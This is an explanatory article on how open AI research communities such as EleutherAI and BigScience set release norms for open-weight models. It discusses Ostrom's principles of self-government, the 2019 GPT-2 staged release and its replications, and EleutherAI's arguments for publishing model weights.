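# Self-governance norms in open AI research communities

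## Open AI communities and the rules they can make

Open AI research communities are groups of people who build artificial intelligence models together and publish them for anyone to use. Some have a name and leaders, such as EleutherAI, which began as an online chat group in 2020, and BigScience, a research project that ran for about a year with more than a thousand volunteers. Far more people belong to no group and modify models that others have published. For most of the period since 2019, few laws dealt directly with this work, and the people doing it made their own rules about which models to publish, how to document them and what users may do with them.

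### Open-weight models and derivatives

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model.

"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source". In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve "open source" for models whose essential components, such as code, training data and documentation, are public under terms that let people use, study, change and share the model for any purpose. They add that people still disagree about which components must be included and whether a model can be called open source if certain uses are banned. Mozilla's *The State of Open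 Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of training data that the standard definition requires. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind that definition, explains in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that without the data or the code, the original developer's choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

People build on these models mainly by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new data to change what they do. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. A model made by altering another is called a derivative. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open projects, describes other ways to make one, including quantising (storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper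 hardware) and distilling (training a small model to imitate a large one). Much of this work is mundane. For example, SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, fine-tuned models from the French company Mistral to improve their Polish. But fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that the original developer put in on purpose. An uncensored model is a derivative altered so that it no longer refuses requests the original would refuse.

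People share and download derivatives through hosting platforms. The largest is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name. By the end of November 2026 it held more than 3 million public models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Hugging Face报告*, and users had created about 2 million new repositories (project pages for models, datasets or applications) in the first ten months of the year. More than 170,000 of the models were derived from Qwen, a model family by the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, quoting an earlier Hugging Face report, put the growth in Qwen derivatives at roughly 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, no committee could read the documentation for every new Qwen derivative, let alone test the models.

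### Why nobody can recall a released model

A developer who discovers that a closed model gives dangerous advice can correct it, block the users who exploited the fault or switch the model off, and the change takes effect for everyone from the next request. With an open-weight model, each person who downloaded the file has a complete copy that runs without an internet connection, and the developer cannot see who runs it or for what. Publishing a corrected version does not change the copies people already have. Deleting the original page stops downloads from that page only, since anyone with the file can upload it elsewhere.

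*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, describes this as having "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that safeguards are relatively easy to remove once the weights are out, so it puts testing before release, including tests in which researchers deliberately retrain the model to do harm. Neither document bases its case on a catastrophe that has already happened. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against taking this as proof of safety. The warning is fair, but the case for restraint against the worst harms still depends on forecasts.

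Timing further weakens late corrections. Hugging Face (2026) found that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If someone discovers a fault in the third month, most interested people will usually have their copies already.

After a model is released, a platform can still remove its page, which makes the model harder to find, and governments can still act on companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export law can reduce the risk if officials apply it at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control at publication. A volunteer group without such powers has by far the most influence when it decides whether to publish, and it can make that decision only once per model.

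### Collectives, projects and the crowd

EleutherAI is the main example of a research collective, a standing group that takes on one project after another. It works mostly through a public Discord chat server that anyone can read. By its own account, members draw little distinction between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators. This openness does not give everyone a vote. An EleutherAI member told Linåker and colleagues that the core team keeps control of its two big software libraries because thousands of people depend on them, and said of the team, "we are the decision makers". Elsewhere on the server, contributors start and run their own projects.

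BigScience was a fixed-term project to train one large multilingual language model, BLOOM, on a French public supercomputer. It drew contributors from about 250 organisations and sorted them into working groups on subjects such as data and modelling. Hugging Face coordinated the work, with between 12 and 45 of its staff on the project full time, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow launched in 2022 to build models that write computer code, followed a similar plan. Projects of this kind can put a lot of effort into rules because the whole group is working towards a single release, but the people who wrote the rules disperse when the project finishes. The same EleutherAI member thought that BigScience's government by committee "was not a great way to govern a research project", because it took so much time and ended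 in compromise.

The remaining kind, barely a community, consists of individuals and small groups who fine-tune, compress and re-upload other people's models, often under pseudonyms. Their influence has grown quickly. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found power shifting from large American companies towards unaffiliated developers, community organisations and China. According to Hugging Face's summary of that research, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. By the summer of 2026, the third-largest source of derivative models was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of well-known models.

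The 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, about 0.01 per cent of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads, so a norm that reached only their publishers would cover much of ordinary use. But users' habits make rules harder to establish. Earlier research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues describes users as "nomadic". They gather around a new model, then leave for the next one, and seldom form lasting groups in which people come to know each other's conduct. A harmful derivative also needs only a handful of downloads to reach the people who want it.

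### Norms and binding agreements

A norm is a shared expectation of conduct that people uphold through approval, reputation or exclusion. A binding agreement is a law, treaty or contract whose breach has consequences that an authority, usually a court or a government, can impose. Open AI communities work mostly with norms, and they express them through a handful of instruments:

- A release decision settles whether to publish a model at all, and when. In a staged release the developer publishes in steps, each wider than the last, with time between them to look for harm.
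- A charter is a statement of the values and working rules that a group's members accept.
- A model card is a short document, published with a model, in which the developer states its data, intended uses, test results and limits.
- A licence sets the legal terms for using, changing and sharing a model. A use-restriction licence permits free use and sharing but forbids listed uses; the main family is RAIL, short for Responsible AI Licenses.
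- Gated access is a download that requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval.

Licences and gates can create legal duties between a developer and a particular user. But the communities lack a binding agreement among developers about what any of them will release, and for several reasons they can hardly enter one.

Because membership is open, a community on a chat server can make promises only on behalf of whoever is there that day. A company can instruct its employees to honour a contract and dismiss those who refuse, but a community member who dislikes a promise can leave and continue elsewhere with the same files and knowledge. Many groups also have no legal personality, the status that lets an organisation own property, sign contracts and answer for them in court. In many legal systems, such an informal group cannot sign in its own name, so its members would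 have to sign one by one. Even a group that signed in good faith could not guarantee what happens to a model it had already published, because it does not control the machines that run the copies.

Some research institutes and projects rely on formal agreements instead. AI Singapore, which builds models for South-East Asian languages from within a university, told Linåker and colleagues that most outside contributions require a contract. In OpenGPT-X, a German project with ten partner organisations, the grant agreement fixed each partner's role. Both also publish open models, and a regulator or treaty secretariat would know whom to contact.

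The difference is one of degree, and EleutherAI's position has changed. It incorporated as a non-profit research institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, so it can sign a contract, which it could not do in 2020. That contract would bind the institute, its staff and its future releases, but not its volunteers' independent work or the people who already hold copies of its models, which have been downloaded more than 100 million times. BigScience also had members with legal personality, including Hugging Face, and each of these could have signed for itself. People who fine-tune models at home are the hardest to bind because, although each is a legal person who could sign a contract, someone would first have to find them.

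### Ostrom's conditions for self-government

Groups without an authority over them do sometimes keep their own rules for generations. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career finding out when. She studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and where whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Economists had expected users to ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took charge. Ostrom compared regimes that had lasted with regimes that had failed, and in 1990 set out eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share. In the wording she later adopted, they come to this:

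1. People know who may use the resource, and where the resource begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more bear more of the cost.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The users, or monitors answerable to them, watch both the resource and each other's conduct.
5. Penalties start very low and grow if a person breaks the rules again.
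6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, small governing bodies sit inside larger ones.

Ostrom derived these principles from observation and did not offer them as a recipe. Three other scholars reviewed over 100 studies that applied the principles, and about two-thirds of the studies supported them.

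Her laboratory experiments help to explain why such rules can hold. Eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose return depended on how much everybody put in. The group did far better with 36 tokens in the shared investment than with the 64 that theory predicts for self-interested players. Players who could not communicate put in even more than 64. Those who could talk face to face agreed on limits and mostly kept to them, though nobody enforced the agreement. Groups that chose their own system of fines achieved 90 per cent of the best possible result. The theoretical prediction roughly held only where players could not communicate and did not know one another's reputations. Regulars on EleutherAI's server talk constantly and have reputations to protect, but someone who uploads a derivative from a new account may have no contact with the community and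 no reputation to lose.

Some of the principles look achievable for an open online community. A collective can let its members help write the rules, and they can easily argue out a complaint in a public discussion thread. *Popular information*, a summary of Ostrom's findings on the Nobel prize's website, explains that participation helps because people are more likely to break rules that outsiders impose or powerful insiders dictate. Governments have largely left the communities room to organise, although that depends on politics. Mozilla noted in September 2026 that Washington had just debated a ban and decided against it. Nesting is also possible, since collectives and individual publishers already work on platforms with their own rules.

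Boundaries are much harder to set. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table of Ostrom's principles, defines the users as the individuals or households with rights to harvest. An open-weight model has no such list of users, because it is published to be open. Monitoring is difficult for the same reason. A farmer can walk along a canal and see who has opened a gate out of turn, but a fine-tuned model may run on someone's home computer, so the community can watch only what people choose to make public, such as uploads, model cards and discussions. Graduated sanctions are limited too. A group can rebuke, suspend and finally expel a member, who will still have a copy of the model. Matching costs to benefits is also awkward, because a developer who spends a week testing a model and writing up its faults does so mainly for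 strangers.

The resource also differs from those in Ostrom's cases. One person's download takes nothing from the next person, so in her classification published weights are closer to a public good, like knowledge, than to a fishery. A reckless release might instead use up public safety, or the public's tolerance of open models. The most dangerous models also pose a weakest-link problem, in which one party's failure undoes the restraint of all the others, whereas an irrigator who steals water usually leaves some for the neighbours.

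## 2019: GPT-2 and the first argument over withholding a model

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 8 million web pages, and could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. At the time, researchers usually published such models along with their papers, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

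OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. The company knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models.

### Four releases in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no release schedule and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the name "staged release" and published the second size of the model. It released the last and largest size on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported.

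| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside | Mean credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A report, a template contract for sharing models | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a stronger detector | 6.91 |

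The credibility scores come from a study by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch. It appeared as an appendix to OpenAI's main report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). For each of the three larger models, OpenAI generated 300 news stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total. Scores differed clearly between the models with 355 million and 774 million parameters, but the difference between the 774 million and 1.5 billion models was too small to be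 statistically significant.

OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason to release the largest model. The reasoning is sound but limited, because the comparison was with a model that anyone could already download. In a staged release, each step makes the next look less consequential, even if the difference between the first and last models is large. An earlier Cornell test, in which a person had selected the better samples, was less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72 per cent of one group found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles.

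The other checks also gave mixed results. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing, and the resulting models produced propaganda mostly consistent with each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95 per cent of the time, well short of the 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy that the company had estimated in August would be needed in real use.

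OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. It found people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical understanding, but the discussion had declined by mid-May and there was no strong evidence that anyone was acting on it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of monitoring would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

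Outside researchers could study the unreleased versions only on OpenAI's terms. Four institutions got access through a legal agreement, a controlled interface or both. Under the template contract, a partner could not pass the model to anyone else, had to report every four weeks, and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. These agreements were legally binding, but only on the people who had asked OpenAI for the model, so they placed no obligations on anyone who built a copy.

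### Hype, open research and easy copying

A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that most academics in the field thought that the model was nothing special, since it was largely a bigger version of an earlier one, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract press coverage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for letting a few journalists try the full model before researchers could, and for publishing a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment.

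Howard thought the academics were missing the point. He argued that the hard part of a technology is often showing that something can be done at all, and said every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. The complaint about evidence was harder to answer, because OpenAI did most of its testing after the announcement.

Others worried about what secrecy would do to research. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's published work and check each other's claims. He also argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as Photoshop did. EFF added that private laboratories already had commercial reasons to keep their work secret, and that the expectation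 of openness was one of the few pressures to publish. If a respected laboratory broke with that expectation, others might decide that they could too.

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He argued that the comparison with Photoshop failed because people mainly inform each other in words, and large numbers of short, varied, realistic comments could fake public support for anything. He also thought GPT-2 was a good case to practise on, because a mistake would do little harm and the field needed to set some expectations before harder cases arrived. But he doubted that researchers could fully regulate themselves, since some organisation will eventually do whatever is legal and profitable, so he also wanted laws and international agreements.

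Almost everyone agreed that somebody would copy the model soon. Howard estimated that a month's training would cost about $50,000 in computing, perhaps double with trial and error. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard still valued the couple of months' warning. Computer security researchers commonly give others time to prepare before publishing the details of a flaw, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that courtesy. EFF rejected the comparison because a vendor can fix a software flaw, after which the details come out, but nobody could issue a patch for believable fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for ending the secrecy. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

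After February, OpenAI partly addressed its critics' concerns. It shared the larger models it had withheld with academics and eventually published them all. Some other laboratories followed its example. Lawfare noted that the team behind GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, at first withheld its large version, partly because of OpenAI's argument. It also noted that the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model about as large as those already public. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model.

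### Connor Leahy withholds his copy

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the people who had tried. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimated that it had taken him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros. Google had given him the computing power, the expensive part, through a free programme for researchers. He said he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In a long companion essay he argued for release, partly in the hope that it would help people learn to deal with misinformation online, and asked readers to challenge his reasoning.

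Three OpenAI employees, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, spent an hour talking with Leahy. He found them respectful and learned a good deal, but he still intended to publish the model. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, then persuaded him not to. On 13 June, a week after his announcement, Leahy explained why he would keep the model to himself in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (Leahy, 2019).

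He still disagreed with OpenAI about GPT-2 and stood by most of what he had written, but concern about the precedent had changed his mind. He argued that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers need accepted safety norms before then. In his view, delaying a release for further evaluation should be normal, and nobody should lose standing for it, even if the worry turns out to be mistaken. If researchers who hold back are ridiculed or overtaken by rivals, he reasoned, everyone learns to hurry and precautions get worse. He would therefore respect OpenAI's concern, even though he thought it misplaced, to help make such respect a habit.

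His copy was also much worse than he had believed. Leahy's *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019) compared it with GPT-2 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On three standard tests GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He admitted that he had made "rookie mistakes" by letting test material mix with training material and using measures whose mathematics he did not understand. The sample texts he had shown came from a version only halfway through training. He doubted that his model was as dangerous a text generator as even the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February.

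This discovery at first made him more inclined to publish, since there was so little left to fear. He held back because someone might use the weights as a shortcut to a better model, and because publishing would undercut his message. He called the decision mostly symbolic. It was also partial, because his code and instructions for building the dataset were already online, as was a mid-sized model slightly larger than the biggest OpenAI had then released.

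### Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen release theirs

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a working 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. OpenAI had just released its 774-million-parameter version and would not release the largest for more than two months. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had again supplied.

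They argued that OpenAI's delay could protect the public only if the model was hard to copy. They had copied it with no previous experience of language modelling, and reasoned that many others could too, including people who would not announce it. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so withholding them hampered defenders. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, later recorded the replication and also concluded that a capable bad actor could have done this before the official release.

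Leahy and the Brown students, Gokaslan and Cohen, made different decisions, but all three thought that keeping GPT-2 itself secret did little good. Leahy concluded that this made it a low-stakes case for establishing a habit of restraint, while Gokaslan and Cohen concluded that the secrecy should end. The students did not address the question of precedent. Leahy's argument depends on other researchers considering it, because his example becomes a norm only if they feel some obligation to follow it.

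Leahy's restraint therefore gave very little protection. It kept a poor copy off the internet for about ten weeks, until a good one appeared. Solaiman and colleagues recognised the general problem when they wrote that the effect of one group's decision to publish often depends on what others decide. Still, the episode shows that a person with no legal duty to withhold a model, and a public commitment to release it, can be persuaded to hold back within a week.

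Conversation seems to have mattered, much as it did in Ostrom's experiments. Leahy spoke with OpenAI's staff for an hour. The Brown team tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and got no answer, though nothing in their post suggests that a conversation would have changed their minds about release. OpenAI did not treat the team as offenders. Its final report described their release in neutral terms and thanked Gokaslan, Cohen and Leahy together for comments on a draft. There was perhaps little to punish, since the Brown model had caused no visible harm by November, but no one had yet faced any consequences for breaking the new norm.

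### Later judgements

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the field did not agree on firm publication norms in 2019. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, whose *Why Release a Large Language Model* cited his writing to support the view that delaying releases does not provide security. According to Wikiwand's *Connor Leahy*, he has since become US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI.

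Jack Clark, who helped announce GPT-2 and later moved to the AI company Anthropic, reviewed the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that every misuse on OpenAI's list had occurred, but mostly with far better models, much later, and with less effect than he had expected. In his view, the most disruptive use so far was mass-producing low-grade content for money, which the list had left out. OpenAI had imagined opponents as skilled and well funded as itself, but in practice misuse spread once simple interfaces let unskilled people take part. He also regretted that the company had run too few experiments to support its specific warnings.

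Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown post fits this explanation, since its authors said they started because OpenAI had withheld the model. GROVER, which Clark also lists, fits less well, because its makers were also cautious about releasing their model. Nobody can know how many copies would have appeared if OpenAI had published everything in February.

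Clark also estimated that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper so quickly. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes on his weblog, beat GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests with a model that took about three hours and $73 to train. Withholding a model of fixed ability therefore delays others less each year, although reproducing the strongest current model may still cost far more than a student can raise.

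## EleutherAI's case for release, 2020 to 2026

In July 2020, a year after he withheld his copy of GPT-2, Connor Leahy started a Discord server with Sid Black and Leo Gao to build a free copy of GPT-3. OpenAI had described the 175-billion-parameter model in a paper earlier that year, but it sold access through an API and did not release the weights. The new group, which soon named itself EleutherAI after the Greek word for liberty, wanted a model of similar ability that anyone could download and study.

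Few of the early members worked in machine learning. Most were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the group's account of its first two years. They began with a dataset, the Pile, which they published at the end of 2020. It contained 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, books and computer code. They then trained GPT-Neo (March 2021, up to 2.7 billion parameters), GPT-J (June 2021, 6 billion) and GPT-NeoX-20B (February 2022, 20 billion) on the Pile. Volunteers could not have paid to train GPT-NeoX-20B themselves. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, supplied the 96 specialised processors, which ran for about two and a half months.

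When EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, each was the largest English-language model of its type that anyone could download. But they had only about 1.5, 3 and 11 per cent as many parameters as GPT-3, and EleutherAI never trained a model of GPT-3's size.

### How the group decides

EleutherAI had no membership list in this period. According to Phang and colleagues, anyone who joined the server could call themselves a member. A project began when someone had a question and persuaded others to help. Once they had a clear plan, they could ask for a share of the group's computing power. Nobody needed permission to start a project, but training a model with billions of parameters required expensive hardware, so in practice the people who allocated that hardware had a say in any large release.

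EleutherAI's core team keeps control of its two main software libraries, one for training models and one for testing them, but the staff are happy to give up control of other projects. An EleutherAI member told Linåker and colleagues that when someone suggests an idea the staff have no time for, they ask that person to lead it.

Working in public makes hazardous information harder to handle. Phang and colleagues wrote that the group thought seriously about the risks of its major releases but could not examine every conversation as closely, so it relied on "community norms" to keep people responsible. Someone who finds a way to make models more capable may discuss it publicly before anyone asks whether to keep it quiet. By contrast, BigScience worked in an invitation-only chat group, and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes image datasets, did much of its research on a private server.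 EleutherAI's openness made it easy for newcomers to take part, but it also removed the stage at which a group could decide to withhold information.

### The argument for release

While still working towards a model of GPT-3's size, EleutherAI published a short defence of the plan, arguing that important safety research needs a model's weights. Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, requires looking inside the model, but people who use it through a company's interface see only the answers. Small models are not always a good substitute, because some abilities, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large ones. The group thought that the first AI able to transform society might simply be a much larger version of existing models. Because GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, EleutherAI's members were confident that models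 of that size were safe enough to study, and they wanted the research done before more dangerous ones arrived.

EleutherAI also argued that withholding the weights came too late. It estimated that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that a simple design would keep improving as developers spent more on it. OpenAI expected to be at most about six months ahead of groups copying its work, and organisations in the United States, China and South Korea had already announced large models. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause nearly all the harm, and that these actors could build their own models.

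Finally, EleutherAI argued that secrecy does not protect the public from machine-written disinformation. Troll farms were already cheap, and recommendation algorithms already spread falsehoods. EleutherAI thought people needed to study such attacks and develop defences, and that restricting one tool would mostly obstruct that work. It accused large companies of "security theatre" for selling access to a model while presenting the restricted access as a contribution to safety.

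Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) repeated much of this in *GPT-NeoX-20B* when they released the group's largest model. They added that the people who wanted to keep language models private did not propose to stop using the models themselves, only to keep others from having them. They considered companies and governments far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm.

The argument is most convincing for governments and large companies, which could train their own models, and weaker for everyone else. The two figures of 99 per cent are guesses with no calculation behind them, and the assumption that a few capable actors cause nearly all the harm now looks doubtful. Jack Clark's review of GPT-2 found that misuse spread once simple interfaces let unskilled people take part, and one person was responsible for the best-known misuse of GPT-J, in 2022. Such people might do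 less damage than a government, but withholding a model can stop them for a while.

### Releasing what others already have

EleutherAI also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what such a system might do. Leahy later described this limit partly in terms of ability, saying that the group would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art, which in effect meant releasing only what others already had.

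EleutherAI's argument implies that if most of the harm comes from showing that something is possible, the group that goes first is responsible for it and those that follow add little. By this standard, releasing GPT-NeoX-20B was easy to justify. Black and colleagues ranked it as the thirteenth largest model of its type, and some companies had models with more than 500 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 26 per cent of questions correctly without being shown examples, compared with 41 per cent for the largest GPT-3. EleutherAI never had the hardware to approach its own limit, so nobody knows whether it would have kept to it.

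The organizations with stronger models were mostly large companies, and almost none of them let outsiders download the weights. The largest comparable models that the public could download had 13 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX-20B beat one of them on 22 of 32 tests. When EleutherAI decided what was safe to publish, it considered only whether a release was routine by industry standards, even though the same release could be unprecedented for everyone outside the industry.

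No outside body decides what is unprecedented, so each developer judges its own case. EleutherAI did not say where between 175 billion and one quadrillion parameters it would stop, and size is a poor guide to what a model can do. Hugging Face's SmolLM team told Linåker and colleagues that it wanted to prove small models can compete with larger ones. Comparing what models can do makes more sense, but companies do not reveal everything they have built. That uncertainty at least encourages caution, since a group that knows only about published models will tend to underestimate how far ahead the leaders are.

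The norm has a more serious problem when many groups follow it. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and several open groups are six months behind. In July, each can truthfully say that others already have this ability, so each may publish. The norm would have stopped them only between January and July, when they could not have built the model anyway. It therefore sets no upper limit on what groups that always trail can make public, and restrains a group only if it catches up with the leaders.

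The time to notice problems with closed models before open models catch up may also be getting shorter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) put the lag at six to twelve months, and by September 2026 Mozilla put it at about four months. EleutherAI had inferred from GPT-3's uneventful first year that models of its size were not catastrophic. But a company can monitor and filter the use of a closed model, so a few months without incident are weak evidence of what will happen when people can run a similar model without those controls.

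EleutherAI did not treat being behind other labs as sufficient reason to release a model. Black and colleagues wrote that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and urged anyone considering releasing a powerful model to think about what to release, how and when. This is sensible advice, but they did not say when a model that others already had should stay private. Another group could easily follow EleutherAI's example and ignore the caveat.

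### Did open models speed up the race?

Some people who worried about AI risk objected that researchers with no interest in safety could download the models too. If open weights make safety research easier, they probably also make it easier to build more capable systems, which could leave less time to make those systems safe.

Black and colleagues acknowledged the risk but expected it to be small. The organisations pushing hardest for more capable models already had better ones, so they had little to gain from GPT-NeoX-20B. Black and colleagues thought the most valuable knowledge was that larger models work better, which everyone had known since GPT-3. The release would mainly benefit people with less money and equipment. Far more staff at the large laboratories worked on capabilities than on ethics or safety, so giving outsiders access might improve the balance.

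The argument that leading developers gained nothing from EleutherAI's releases is reasonable for the model weights, but EleutherAI also published data and software that companies used. Israel's AI21 Labs confirmed to the group that it had trained Jurassic-1, a model much larger than GPT-NeoX-20B, on the Pile. Microsoft used the Pile for its Megatron-Turing model. Both companies could have collected their own text, so the Pile may have saved them little time, but it is hard to argue that they gained nothing.

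The group also came to describe faster progress as a benefit. In her 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, executive director Stella Biderman asked for more public funding so that the United States could keep its lead. She also complained that mathematicians could not use Minerva, Google's private model for mathematics, and said that EleutherAI had been reproducing it.

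### The research that followed

EleutherAI had promised that open models would make safety research possible, and researchers did use them. Black and colleagues describe one group that compared GPT-J's arithmetic with its training data, the Pile, and found that the model did much better on calculations that appeared there often. This suggests that it was partly recalling answers instead of working them out. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on GPT-3, because the company had not released its training data. Other researchers studied how much training text models memorise, which matters for privacy, and where models store particular facts.

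Black and colleagues cited seven works as evidence that public models had already enabled research on the limits and ethics of language models. At least one dates from 2020, before EleutherAI had released any model, so the list is better evidence for openness in general than for EleutherAI's own contribution. EleutherAI also released about 150 partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B, saved at regular intervals, so others could study how abilities develop during training.

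Biderman told the Senate forum that hundreds of researchers had used the group's models. Nobody seems to have made an independent count, and how much of the work made AI safer is even harder to tell. Much of it was about understanding models, which can help people control them or improve them. Some of it would probably have happened a little later with other open models. Still, the prediction that outsiders would do useful research with the weights came true. Several of the studies also depended on the training data, which most developers of open-weight models do not publish.

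### Conjecture, the institute and calls for a pause

In March 2022 Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, an AI safety research company that, unlike EleutherAI, would keep its models private by default. It planned to consult outside safety researchers before making any exception. Leahy said that EleutherAI had never intended to publish everything either, and that its policy would not change. But he had found it difficult to contain hazardous information in such an open community. Since nobody can take information back, he wanted a rule that gave people time to think before they shared it.

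EleutherAI published its work unless someone noticed a danger in time and persuaded people to keep quiet, while Conjecture kept its work private unless someone made a case for publication. The two organisations could therefore have behaved quite differently even if they had agreed about every individual model. A company with a fixed staff can follow Conjecture's rule much more easily than a server that anyone can join.

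In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was forming a non-profit research institute, funded by donations and grants, because most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a full-time job. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working on research full-time. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took charge, and Leahy gave up his leadership role but joined the board. Discussion on the server stayed public. The institute would focus more on interpretability and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), since many others were now releasing large models and it no longer needed to build its own in order to study them.

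EleutherAI also became more careful about data. In July 2024 journalists reported that the Pile included subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos, and some of the videos' creators accused EleutherAI of theft. In June 2025 the institute and its partners published the Common Pile, which contains only text whose licences allow this use. Biderman had warned the Senate forum that uncertainty about copyright discouraged developers from disclosing their data.

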